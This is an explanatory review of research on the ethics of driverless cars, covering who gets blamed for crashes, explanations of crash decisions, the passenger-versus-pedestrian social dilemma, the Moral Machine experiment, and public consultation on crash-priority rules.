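Dawtry and Callan's own experiments give companies little reason to hope that blame for a driverless car will spare the people behind it. In one experiment, 145 people read about accidents such as a metal rod piercing a factory worker's shoulder. Some of the stories involved "an autonomous fabrication robot" and others "a fabrication machine", but they were otherwise identical. On a seven-point scale, participants blamed the robot 0.29 points more than the machine, apparently because they thought it more able to plan and control itself. They blamed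 the manager in charge of safety equally in both cases. In another experiment, people blamed a military robot more for a civilian's death when it was more sophisticated, but they did not blame the humans responsible for its safe operation any less.

This seems to conflict with Meier and colleagues' finding that people who blame one agent more blame the other less. The manager's role may explain the difference. Dawtry and Callan told participants that the manager was directly responsible for employees' safety, and that duty is the same whatever the machine is called. If this is right, a law that makes a named company responsible for a car's safety would help keep blame from shifting to the car. It would also make it harder for developers to escape responsibility, as Ladak and colleagues worry they might.

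### Explaining the choice afterwards

Malle and colleagues propose that a machine that makes moral choices should be able to explain them. An explanation might give people some of the insight into a robot that they have into a repairman. As Dawtry and Callan point out, a robot cannot put its thoughts into words, and onlookers often can't tell whether an accident resulted from a choice.

For a car, a useful explanation would come from records made during the crash. A motion planner could save the paths it compared, the risks it estimated for each person and the score of each path. Investigators could then see whether the car never detected the pedestrian, detected her but misjudged her speed, or predicted the collision correctly but gave more weight to something else. Only the last of these failures is a moral choice in the sense of the trolley case. When a single neural network handles most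 of the driving, there may be no separate scores to save. Software could still produce a fluent explanation afterwards, but it might not describe what made the car swerve.

An explanation can be true without justifying what the car did. "The left-hand path had the lowest score" explains why the car hit a cyclist, but the cyclist's family will want to know why the scoring was acceptable. Only the people who set the priorities can answer that, so the company should have to explain its choice of priorities as well as the car's behaviour.

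Chen and Xie's results suggest that explanations may increase public disapproval. Honestly explaining a car's choice will usually mean saying that engineers set its priorities, and in the mine scenario that information made people less willing to accept the sacrifice. A chatty car with a human name might meet less disapproval while revealing much less. Explanations are still worth requiring, because investigators and courts need them to find out what went wrong and who was responsible. But a company should not expect explanations to reduce the blame it receives, and a regulator should not judge them by how well they calm people.

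## How to weigh passengers against people outside the car

Many people would weigh a car's passengers against pedestrians differently for cars in general than for the car they would ride in, so public opinion depends on which one people are asked about.

### Praising one car and buying another

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) found this split in six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. *Science* published the work in 2016, and Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints that version with notes.

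The 182 people in the first survey considered a car that must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), their median rating for the most moral way to program cars was 85, but their median prediction of how companies would program them was 70. So they expected cars to be less utilitarian than they thought cars should be, whereas Myers and Everett's participants expected AI advisers to be utilitarian and distrusted utilitarian advice. Perhaps people asked about a car think of a company that wants to please its customers rather than a cold machine.

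In the second survey, of 451 people, the number of pedestrians ranged from one to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved and was strong at about five or more.

In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a co-worker or a relative. Approval of sacrificing the passengers was lower when the other passenger was a relative, though it stayed above the middle of the scale. Participants then rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car, on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for a utilitarian car that would sacrifice them and their relative.

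In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy. A car that would swerve into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three questions. The prospect of being sacrificed put buyers off, since they showed no such reluctance about a car that would sacrifice a pedestrian.

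The last two surveys were about the law. In the fifth, 376 people thought it about equally moral for a human driver and for a car's software to sacrifice the person inside. They were more willing to have the law require this of the software than of the driver, but average agreement with such a law was below the midpoint in every version. In the sixth, 393 people rated how likely they would be to buy a driverless car if the law did or did not require it to minimise casualties. The median rating was 59 without the requirement and 21 with it.

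That gap is the best-known result of the six surveys and the one to treat most carefully. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2015, and the participants had just read a story in which the car might kill them. An actual buyer would hear far more about the car's overall safety. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap reflects opinion at the start of a public debate and may not last.

### Why this is a social dilemma

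In a social dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if they all act selfishly than if none do. Cars could create such a dilemma. In an invented example, 1,000 people all own utilitarian cars. Anyone who switches to a passenger-protecting car cuts their own risk by 1 unit and adds 3 units in total to the risk of the other 999 people, or about 0.003 units each. The table shows how one person's risk changes.

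| This person's car | Nobody else switches | Everybody else switches |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | +3 |
| Passenger-protecting | −1 | +2 |

Switching is better by 1 unit in both columns, so each person has a reason to do it. If all 1,000 switch, each gains 1 unit of safety but loses 3, ending up 2 units worse off than at the start. An owner is worse off once more than 333 other people have switched. Someone who never travels by car fares worst, because they face the extra danger and get none of the protection.

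The example depends on the figure of 3 units. If protecting the owner added only half a unit to everyone else's risk, all 1,000 people would gain from passenger-protecting cars and there would be no dilemma. When one passenger and one pedestrian are equally likely to die, protecting the passenger moves the danger from one to the other without changing the total. Protecting the passenger raises the total danger when several people outside the car are at risk, or when seat belts and airbags would have saved the passenger in a crash that a pedestrian could not survive. The real figure has to come from data on crashes and injuries, not from opinion surveys.

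The usual remedy for a social dilemma is a rule that binds everyone. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that a rule requiring utilitarian cars could backfire by putting buyers off and keeping human drivers on the road for longer. The worry is reasonable even if few buyers would be put off. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some city, and that deaths would fall to 20 if passenger-protecting cars replaced them all, or 19 if utilitarian cars did. If 60% of drivers switched to passenger-protecting cars, 52 people would die each year. A rule requiring utilitarian cars would raise that number if it put off more than about one in eighty of those buyers.

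By the same numbers, buyers would have little to fear from the rule. If each sacrifice killed one passenger and saved two other people, the rule would kill one passenger a year in the whole city, even if everyone rode in driverless cars. Replacing the human drivers would save about 80 people. Someone who refused a utilitarian car out of fear for their own life would probably be making a mistake, and a regulator could try to correct it before giving up on the rule.

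Later surveys raise doubts about how selfish buyers are. In 2021 and early 2022, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues asked 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan which car they would buy (*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, 2022). In Britain, 46% chose a car that saves the most people and 23% chose one that protects its passengers. In Japan, 57% chose a car that always spares pedestrians. When participants chose between cars at different prices, the British valued the car that saves the most people about £3,200 more than the one that protects its passengers.

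But these preferences shifted when participants considered their family. When they imagined that a young relative would often ride in the car, 57% of the British and 40% of the Japanese chose a car that protects passengers. When they imagined that the relative would often be a pedestrian, 50% of the British and 74% of the Japanese chose a car that spares pedestrians. An advertisement showing a child in the back seat might therefore be enough to bring the dilemma back.

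Martin, Kusev and van Schaik argue in *Autonomous Vehicles* that Bonnefon and colleagues, by asking people to imagine only the passenger's position, created the conflict between what people called moral and what they would buy. In Martin and colleagues' first experiment, some of the 300 participants read about a lone passenger whose car is heading for ten pedestrians. Others read that the person in the story could be either the passenger or one of the ten. Participants then divided £50,000 between a utilitarian car and a passenger-protecting one. The conflict disappeared when the story mentioned both positions.

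This is good evidence of which rule people would accept, but it does not remove the dilemma. Somebody who walks as much as they ride still gains 1 unit by choosing a passenger-protecting car, because the cars that endanger them on foot belong to other people. Remembering that you are sometimes a pedestrian is a reason to vote for a rule that restrains everyone, but it gives you no selfish reason to give up a passenger-protecting car while others keep theirs.

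### Answering as a passenger or as a pedestrian

Frank and colleagues measured how much people's answers depend on whose position they imagine being in. In their first study, a car had to kill either one pedestrian or its one passenger. Participants sacrificed the pedestrian 32% of the time when they imagined being the passenger, 31% as onlookers and 23% when they imagined being the pedestrian. People favoured themselves a little, but most of those who imagined being the passenger still spared the pedestrian.

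Time to think made a bigger difference. Participants with five seconds to answer sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, while those with thirty seconds did so 36.5% of the time. However, Frank and colleagues excluded the quarter of the sample who answered too slowly under time pressure or too quickly without it, so the comparison is partly between people who decide fast and people who decide slowly. In the last of the seven studies, 128 people in a Danish laboratory made 84 decisions each, and the researchers excluded nobody. Time pressure cut the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian by 29% in that study, compared with 56% in the first, so the effect is probably real but smaller than it first looked.

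The Danish participants decided from all three positions, in dilemmas with up to four people on each side. With time to think, they sacrificed the pedestrians in 58% of decisions as passengers, 50% as onlookers and 43% as pedestrians. They also tended to save the larger group. The odds of sacrificing the pedestrians were 4.6 times as high with four passengers as with one, and 3.6 times as high when a pedestrian was crossing against a red light.

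Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, tested how many lives must be saved before people will sacrifice their own. In four experiments, they asked 1,390 participants in Germany to imagine being a passenger, pedestrian or onlooker. Two experiments weighed the life of one passenger against the lives of one, two, five or ten pedestrians, and the other two weighed one pedestrian against the same numbers of passengers. People favoured their own side in all four, but more of them accepted their own death as the number of people it would save grew. In one experiment, most of those imagining themselves as the passenger said they would die to save two pedestrians.

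The onlookers mostly chose to save the larger group. When five or ten pedestrians were at risk, the onlookers answered much as the pedestrians did. In one of the experiments with several passengers, they answered as the passengers did once there were two people in the car. Most impartial people may therefore favor saving a clearly larger group, whether it is inside or outside the car.

People might choose self-sacrifice in a survey just to look good. To check, Mayer and colleagues used a method that hides each person's answer. A participant sees a sensitive statement alongside a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December", and says only whether exactly one of them is true. Suppose the harmless statement is true of 20% of people, and 60% report exactly one true statement. If *p* is the share for whom the sensitive statement is true, then 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.6, so *p* is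 about 67%, although nobody has revealed their own answer. According to Mayer's summary in *Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas* (2022), a wish to look good did not seem to explain the willingness to self-sacrifice. However, people who answer sincerely can still be mistaken about what they would accept for themselves.

The studies disagree most when the choice is between one passenger and one person outside the car. Most participants in Frank and colleagues' first study, and in most of the German groups, sacrificed the passenger, but only 23% of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants approved of doing so. Differences in wording and presentation may explain the disagreement, though it is unclear which ones do. The disagreement matters because, when the numbers are equal, the choice depends entirely on how much weight each side is given.

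A company that consults only its customers will hear from people who think as passengers. Asking respondents to be neutral may not fully correct this. In Frank and colleagues' six online studies, respondents who took an onlooker's perspective gave almost the same answers as those who took a passenger's, perhaps because most of the onlookers often travelled by car. A consultation should recruit people who mainly walk or cycle, and report their answers separately.

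### Exchange rates between passengers and pedestrians

A policy needs to specify how many passengers' lives would justify hitting a pedestrian. In *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues estimated this from 12,815 decisions made by 1,317 Swedes in 2017. In the scenario, a huge rock falls in front of a car. The car can drive into the rock, killing everyone inside, or swerve and kill the people on a pedestrian crossing. The car and the crossing each held one to five people, and the researchers asked participants to answer as impartial spectators.

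In the basic version, where all the pedestrians are adults crossing lawfully, 78% of decisions sacrificed the passengers. This share fell to 61% when the pedestrians were crossing against a red light and rose to 89% when they were ten-year-old children. Habla and colleagues used a statistical model to find when the average participant would be indifferent between sacrificing the passengers and sacrificing the pedestrians. The table shows how many passengers it takes to balance the first pedestrian, and how many for each additional one.

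| People on the crossing | First pedestrian | Each further pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Adults crossing lawfully | 4.4 | 1.05 |
| Adults crossing on red | 2.4 | 0.86 |
| Ten-year-old children | 5.9 | 1.45 |

With one adult crossing lawfully, the average participant would sacrifice four passengers but not five. A second pedestrian raises the balance point to about 5.4, so the car should then sacrifice all five. The first and last columns come from the same model, but quoting only one of them would be misleading. From the first alone, someone could conclude that Swedes value a lawful pedestrian more than four times as much as a passenger, and from the last alone, that they value the two equally.

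The first pedestrian counts for so much because the model includes a fixed reluctance to swerve, worth about 3.3 passengers in the basic version. Pedestrians were in danger only if the car swerved, so participants may have wanted to protect pedestrians or disliked making the car turn towards anybody. Frank and colleagues reversed the car's original path and found no significant change, which suggests protecting pedestrians was the main motive. But Habla and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Meder and colleagues, whose participants generally thought it reasonable to stay in the lane and brake hard, even when this did not minimise the expected harm. The Swedish figure may therefore be too high for a pedestrian who is already in the car's path.

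People also disagreed more sharply than the averages suggest. In the basic version, 53% of participants sacrificed the passengers every time, 8% always sacrificed the pedestrians, and 24% saved the larger group whenever the groups differed in size. Perhaps few individuals hold a view close to the average, which is that one pedestrian is worth 4.4 passengers. The rate for children is also sensitive to the choice of model. Habla and colleagues' simpler model, which ignores differences between people, implies 1.06 passengers for each additional child instead of 1.45. Its figures for the first pedestrian are much closer to those in the table, at 4.3, 2.5 and 5.6.

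People asked only about deadly dilemmas will treat them as important. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead asked 1,032 Koreans to choose between driverless cars that differed in whether they protected the driver or the pedestrian, who was liable for accidents, the yearly chance of an accident, how far the owner could personalise the software, and the price. Because the cars differed in several ways at once, the choices show what people will give up to get something else.

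Whether the car protected the driver or the pedestrian had no significant effect on its average appeal. People preferred cars with a lower chance of accidents, and they wanted the manufacturer or software developer to be liable instead of the driver. Those who want drivers protected may cancel out those who want pedestrians protected in the average. Male, urban and lower-income participants were more likely to prefer cars that protect drivers. Still, if these choices resemble real ones, a rule about crash priorities would reduce sales less than the American surveys suggest, and a company could offset some of the loss by accepting liability.

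### Equal weight, passenger priority or priority for those at risk

Giving passengers and people outside the car equal weight means counting the same risk equally for everyone. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcyclist when its passenger is more likely to survive than the motorcyclist. If swerving has a 2% chance of killing the passenger and hitting the motorcyclist has a 20% chance of killing him, the car should swerve under equal weight. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the passenger or the motorcyclist would also have reason to choose swerving, though less clearly, because some people will never be passengers.

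The main objection to giving passengers and people outside the car equal weight is that it ignores how the danger arose. It could allow a car to leave the road and kill one person on the pavement to save two passengers. For this reason, some official guidelines limit the sacrifice of uninvolved people.

Those who favour passenger priority can argue that passengers are owed a special duty because they have handed over control and cannot brake or steer to save themselves, much as Thomson's trolley passengers depend on the driver. People also accept that a doctor will put her own patients first. Passenger priority may also save pedestrians if it persuades more people to switch to driverless cars.

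But a doctor may not take a kidney from somebody else's patient to save her own patient, which fits Foot's view that the duty to avoid injuring people is stronger than the duty to help them. Human drivers who save themselves don't set a precedent either, because a company protecting a customer is not acting in self-defence. Passengers already have seat belts, airbags and a steel frame, so strict priority would give more protection to the people who usually need it least. A mild priority is easier to defend, and it would matter mainly in close cases. Even if the passenger's life counted twice as much as the motorcyclist's, the car should still hit the wall, and only a weight above ten would reverse that decision.

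Another approach gives priority to people who did not create the risk. A German government ethics commission said that pedestrians must not be sacrificed to save the passengers of the car that endangers them. Passengers benefit from a heavy, fast machine, so it seems fair that they should also bear its dangers. This approach protects people who never ride, and it gives a company a reason to make its cars drive cautiously near crossings, since its own customers would otherwise be the ones harmed by a mistake.

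It is often hard to say who created a risk. Nobody is to blame for the falling rock in the Swedish story, and a pedestrian who runs out against a red light has done more to cause a crash than a child asleep in the back seat. The occupants of an oncoming car have created the same kind of risk as the passengers, so the rule does not help to choose between them. Strict priority also ignores how many people are at risk, but in the German experiments support for sparing the pedestrian fell as the number of passengers rose. The Swedes gave people crossing on red less protection, but still some, which suggests that fault should change the weight only modestly, if at all.

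Choosing the weights is hard, but in many cases like the motorcyclist's, several choices lead to the same answer. Equal weight, priority for people outside the car, and a mild priority for passengers all rule out protecting passengers from a small risk by imposing a large one on somebody else. A regulator can forbid that without settling whether a passenger and a pedestrian at equal risk should count exactly the same.

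### Who chooses the setting

Takaguchi and colleagues suggest letting buyers set their car's priorities. Some writers call such a control an "ethical knob". Its settings could range from protecting passengers to protecting pedestrians, with saving the most people in between. The argument for it is that people disagree about the right setting and may be more willing to buy a car that matches their values.

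The evidence that choice would increase sales is weaker than it looks. Before hearing about crash settings, 74% of the British participants and 82% of the Japanese said they were likely to buy a driverless car in ten years. If every car had to have the same setting, 47% of the British would buy one that protected passengers, and 60% of the Japanese would buy one that protected pedestrians. Some of this drop may come just from thinking about fatal crashes. About 77% of the British and 79% of the Japanese would buy a car with at least one of the three settings, which is a better estimate of how many would buy if they could choose. But Takaguchi and colleagues did not ask how people would feel if their neighbours could choose too.

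Letting each buyer choose also recreates the social dilemma. In the example with 1,000 people, everyone would have a reason to set the knob to favour themselves, and pedestrians would have no say and no way to tell which cars would protect them. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks a setting is to blame for the harm it does. If so, the knob would shift responsibility towards the user, which is the opposite of what the Korean participants wanted.

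Imposing one setting on all cars solves the dilemma if the setting is good. Pedestrians would know what to expect, and richer buyers could not pay to shift danger onto others. A public body would also have to defend the rule openly. But a uniform rule repeats any mistake in every car and imposes one answer on people who disagree. The British and Japanese results suggest that countries may reasonably want different rules. The rule could also slow sales, though the Korean study gives some reason to think the effect would be small.

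One compromise is to require a minimum level of protection for people outside the car and let users raise it but not lower it. Someone who would rather hit a wall than a child could set the car to do that, but nobody could make themselves safer by putting strangers at greater risk. Takaguchi and colleagues' results suggest that many Japanese buyers would use such an option. Everyone in the car would have to agree to the setting, because one passenger's choice could lead to another's death.

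### When passengers hire the car

Most of this research assumes that the passenger owns the car. A robotaxi passenger buys a ride lasting perhaps fifteen minutes, and the company owns the car and its software. Taking a ride is a smaller decision than buying a car and easier to reverse, so doubts about the crash setting may put off fewer people. The concern that a rule would delay driverless cars would then be weaker for robotaxis. This is an inference, because the surveys of buyers did not ask about single rides.

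The closest experimental evidence comes from Frank and colleagues' fifth study, in which 302 people chose whether to sacrifice one pedestrian or one passenger. The passenger sat in either the driver's usual seat or the back. The car drove itself in both cases, so the seat should have made no difference. The table shows how often participants sacrificed the pedestrian.

| Participant's imagined position | Passenger in front | Passenger in back |
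|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 16% | 30% |
| Passenger | 18% | 45% |
| Onlooker | 26% | 29% |

Frank and colleagues think people hold someone in the driver's seat partly responsible for what the car does. If so, studies that show the passenger in that seat may overstate how willing the public is to sacrifice a robotaxi passenger, who usually sits in the back like any other taxi customer. Even so, most participants spared the pedestrian. With only about 50 people in each group, the individual percentages are rough.

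Robotaxis also change the moral case, because a company that sells transport to the public has a stronger duty to keep its passengers safe. Passengers are also less responsible for the danger than owners are, since they did not choose the car, maintain it or decide when to update its software. That weakens the argument for making them bear the risk, but it doesn't make it fair to shift that risk to a cyclist. The company now profits from the danger, and it can pay compensation but cannot take the passenger's place in a crash.

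A company with a large fleet may have to compensate injured pedestrians as well as passengers, so it has more reason than a private owner to protect both. But if two companies compete for customers, each could gain some by promising to put passengers first, and the social dilemma would return with companies in place of owners. A common minimum standard of protection for people outside the car would stop that competition. The standard should also cover any ethical knob in the app, since a company could otherwise charge extra for a ride that puts more of the danger on people in the street.

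Robotaxis also drive empty between rides. If an empty car can avoid a pedestrian by hitting a wall without endangering anyone else, it should hit the wall, because it has no passengers to protect. This holds under every option for weighing passengers against people outside, but a car that uses the same crash priorities with and without passengers could hit the pedestrian instead. The software therefore needs to detect whether anyone is on board, and it should treat the car as occupied when the sensor data is unclear.

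## How to ask the public for a rule

Most surveys about driverless cars change one or two features of a crash, such as how many pedestrians are in the road. Real crashes differ in many ways at once, and a regulator may want to know which differences the public thinks should count. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) tried to find out by putting millions of imaginary crashes on a website for anyone to judge.

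### The Moral Machine

A visitor to the Moral Machine website sees two drawings of a driverless car whose brakes have failed. In one the car stays on course, and in the other it swerves. Each drawing shows who would die, and the visitor must click on the outcome they prefer. Each group of victims has one to five characters from a cast of 20 that includes a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The site opened in June 2016, went viral, and collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Researchers have since put the same kinds of dilemma to language models, as in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025).

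Visitors judge 13 dilemmas in a session. One is completely random, and the other 12 test six features twice each: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. To test age, the software might set a boy and a girl against an elderly man and an elderly woman. To test number, it puts the same characters on both sides and adds more to one side. It also randomizes which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car or both are on foot, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas.

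The random assignment lets Awad and colleagues isolate the effect of each feature, using conjoint analysis. For age, they compared how often visitors spared the younger group with how often they spared the older one, averaged over all other features. Younger groups were inside the car about as often as older ones and broke the law about as often, so those features cannot explain the difference. The difference was 0.49, meaning visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%.

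An average like this doesn't show how many people hold a view. The figure would be 0.49 if every visitor spared the young about three times in four, or if 49% of visitors always spared the young and the rest chose at random. In the second case, about half the public would not care about age.

Visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They moderately preferred to spare people who were crossing legally. Their preferences for women over men, athletes over large people, and executives over homeless people were weaker but clear. They only slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers. Nearly 500,000 visitors answered questions about themselves, and their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, though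 women did so more strongly.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three broad groups:

- a Western group, with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern group, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern group, with Latin America, France and some places under French influence

The preference for sparing the young was strongest in the Southern group and much weaker in the Eastern group than elsewhere. Southern visitors were also more willing to spare women and fit people, and less inclined to put humans before pets. In richer countries with stronger legal institutions, people were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally.

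The slight preference for pedestrians over passengers was about equally strong in all three groups. One rule for weighing passengers against pedestrians may still not suit every market, because averages over dozens of countries can hide large differences between two of them. Takaguchi and colleagues' Japanese participants, for example, were much keener than their British participants on a car that always spares pedestrians.

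The visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues describe them as similar to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt driverless cars early. Recruiting more such people would not make the sample more typical of the public. The dilemmas also assume that the car can identify with certainty who is in front of it and who will die, which no real car can do. Awad and colleagues therefore warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what society wants.

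### An option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether the lack of a third option, treating both kinds of people equally, had distorted the Moral Machine's results. They asked 2,352 Americans and Britons, who roughly matched their countries' populations, eight questions about how to program cars. About half the participants could only say which kind of person a car should kill to save the other, and their answers closely matched those from the Moral Machine. The others could also choose equal treatment, and most of them did.

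The change was largest for gender. When participants had to choose, 87.7% would save women over men, but when they could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer. That includes the question about passengers and pedestrians. Most surveys that compare these two groups don't offer this option, so part of the preference they find may come from people who favor neither group.

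Bigman and Gray also asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk, while the other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car.

In their reply, Awad and colleagues argued that the wording had made equal treatment too attractive. The first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, although "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe it just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection. In a second study, they gave 843 Americans a third option in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most participants still chose it for gender, fitness and status. But support fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of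 the questions, and 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each feature after finishing their 13 dilemmas. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and users who wanted equal treatment could leave it in the middle. The middle was the most common position for gender, fitness, swerving or staying on course, and passengers or pedestrians, but not for species, number, age or obeying the law. The two methods gave clearly different results only for social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to equal treatment.

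Neither method is clearly better. The sliders started at positions calculated from each user's earlier choices, which may have influenced where users left them, and the users were the same self-selected visitors. Bigman and Gray had better samples, but the wording of their first study favored equality. The two methods gave similar results on most features. Both suggest that people want the number of lives to count, but not gender, fitness or status, and that the most common view gives neither passengers nor pedestrians priority. The results differ mainly on age and, to a lesser extent, on people who cross illegally.

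### What "equally" tells a car to do

Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by hitting a man. A requirement to treat them equally forbids the car to decide by gender, but doesn't determine which of them it should hit. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) call this requirement impartiality and argue that engineers must add a decision rule to it. The car could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between staying and swerving from one crash to the next. All three rules ignore gender, but the woman is certain to die under the first and has an even chance of surviving under the second.

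Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people nine dilemmas in which a car could hit either a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, or a child or an elderly person. Each pair of victims appeared three times, with a different impartial rule as the third option. Participants chose doing nothing 76% of the time when it was offered, choosing at random 67% and alternating 61%. Paulo and colleagues conclude that doing nothing is the most attractive of the three rules. The evidence is indirect, because participants never chose between the rules, only between one rule and two deliberate killings.

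The rules also made people less willing to ignore age. The table shows how many participants chose the third option under each of three wordings.

| Third option | Man or woman | Child or elderly person |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 98% | 77% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 93% | 61% |
| Follow a stated rule, such as choosing at random (Paulo and colleagues) | 90% | 41% |

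Almost everyone wants cars to ignore gender, whichever wording researchers use. Support for ignoring age falls by nearly half as the wording makes that option more concrete. The participants came from different samples, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. But a ministry would report a large majority for ignoring age if it used only the first wording, and a majority for saving the child if it used only the third.

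Doing nothing is a poor rule for choosing between passengers and pedestrians, a choice that none of the nine dilemmas involved. A pedestrian in danger is usually straight ahead, and the passengers are at risk only if the car swerves. A car that always stayed on course would therefore nearly always protect its passengers, even though protecting them is not part of the rule.

Doing nothing can also kill more people than necessary. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a car that will kill both a mother and her child unless it swerves. Swerving left would kill only the child, and swerving right would kill only the mother. They suggest combining two rules, so that the car first rules out the path that kills both and then chooses at random between the other two.

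### Equal chances for passengers and pedestrians

A random choice is harder to defend when one group is larger. In *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims*, Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026) ran three experiments on crashes in which a car could save either one life or many. They still found support for a 50:50 rule, which gives passengers and pedestrians the same chance of survival before the crash. The support persisted under different framings and when participants could choose other lotteries.

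Suppose a car can save either its one passenger or five pedestrians. If *q* is the chance that it saves the pedestrians, the expected number of deaths is *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 5, or 5 − 4*q*. The table compares the expected deaths under the 50:50 rule, a rule of saving the larger group, and a lottery in which each side's chance of being saved is proportional to its size.

| Rule | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Expected deaths |
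|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 lottery | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Proportional lottery | 17% | 83% | 1.67 |
| Save the larger group | 0% | 100% | 1 |

In a hundred such crashes, about 300 people would die under the 50:50 rule, and 100 would die if the car always saved the larger group. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people would have a 50% chance of survival under the 50:50 rule and an 83% chance if the car always saved the larger group.

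The argument for the lottery is that the passenger has as strong a claim to be saved as any one pedestrian, yet a car that always saves the larger group gives the passenger no chance. As *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) explains, fair chances have no value of their own under standard cost-benefit analysis and many consequentialist theories, so one should choose the better outcome even when it is only slightly better. But a person can value fair chances and still think they don't justify two extra deaths. With one person on each side, the lottery adds no deaths, because one person dies either way. With two against one it adds half a death on average, and with five against one it adds two. The lottery is therefore a good way to break ties, but it becomes a worse rule as the groups become more unequal.

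Bigman and Gray's participants favoured equal treatment on every question except number, so it is unclear why people would support the 50:50 rule when the groups differ in size. People who are reluctant to put either passengers or pedestrians first may remain so even when more people die as a result. They may also not have worked out how many more deaths the rule would cause. Researchers could check by telling half the participants the expected number of deaths under each rule. If support for the 50:50 rule collapsed in that group, a regulator would have little reason to adopt it.

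### Drawings, animations and virtual reality

Reading about a crash is very different from seeing one approach. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had 189 people drive a car in virtual reality. People appeared in both lanes, and the driver had to choose a lane. When one lane held one adult and the other two or six, only 7 of the 189 drivers hit the larger group. When the choice was between one and four, 12 did.

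Drivers also tended to spare children over adults and adults over the elderly. Faulhaber and colleagues included kneeling adults to check whether height explained this preference, and drivers still spared the children. Most drivers steered onto the pavement and hit one adult there to save a larger group in the street, most consistently when the group had at least three people. The researchers had expected drivers to protect people on the pavement, who had not stepped into traffic. Many drivers would also drive off a cliff to save others.

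These results agree with the text surveys on the number of lives, but they don't show that virtual reality changes people's choices, because no comparison group answered the same dilemmas in writing. The drivers had only two options, so using virtual reality doesn't answer Bigman and Gray's objection. Some participants also said the car seemed too slow to kill anyone, and one of them drove into a group for that reason instead of off the cliff.

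*Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of presenting the same scenes. The team, from Utrecht University and the Dutch research organisation TNO, showed black-and-white drawings to 103 people and 3D animations to 101 others, mostly students. They avoided virtual reality so that participants would judge as onlookers rather than as drivers or pedestrians. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how relevant various considerations were to what the car should do.

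In scenes with little danger, people who saw the animations gave more weight to physical harm (3.77 against 3.58) and much less to damage to the car (about 3.1 against 3.8). In dangerous scenes, they gave more weight to whether the pedestrian was morally responsible for the situation (3.55 against 3.12). Gros and colleagues describe this pattern as more utilitarian, but participants rated considerations and did not choose whom to save, so it is unclear whether the animations made them more inclined to save the most people. The animations also slightly raised the weight people gave to a victim's social status, although it stayed low. Greater realism may therefore strengthen prejudices as well as concern about harm.

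It is hard to say what caused the differences between the two groups, because they took part about a year apart and the animations differed from the drawings in colour, depth and detail as well as movement. In dangerous scenes, both groups rated choosing by lottery, as under the 50:50 rule, at only about 2.4 out of 5, compared with about 4.6 for physical harm. This suggests that few people see a lottery as a priority, but it does not contradict Matros and colleagues, since a person may think a lottery matters less than harm and still want one when harm is unavoidable.

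### Whether the public should decide

Driverless cars impose risks on people who never agreed to them, and neither engineers nor ethicists have a mandate to decide who bears those risks. Consulting the public gives a rule some legitimacy. Experts also have their own biases. Bonnefon and colleagues cite evidence that people who work in the industry are keener than the public to save passengers, perhaps because they feel a duty to their customers.

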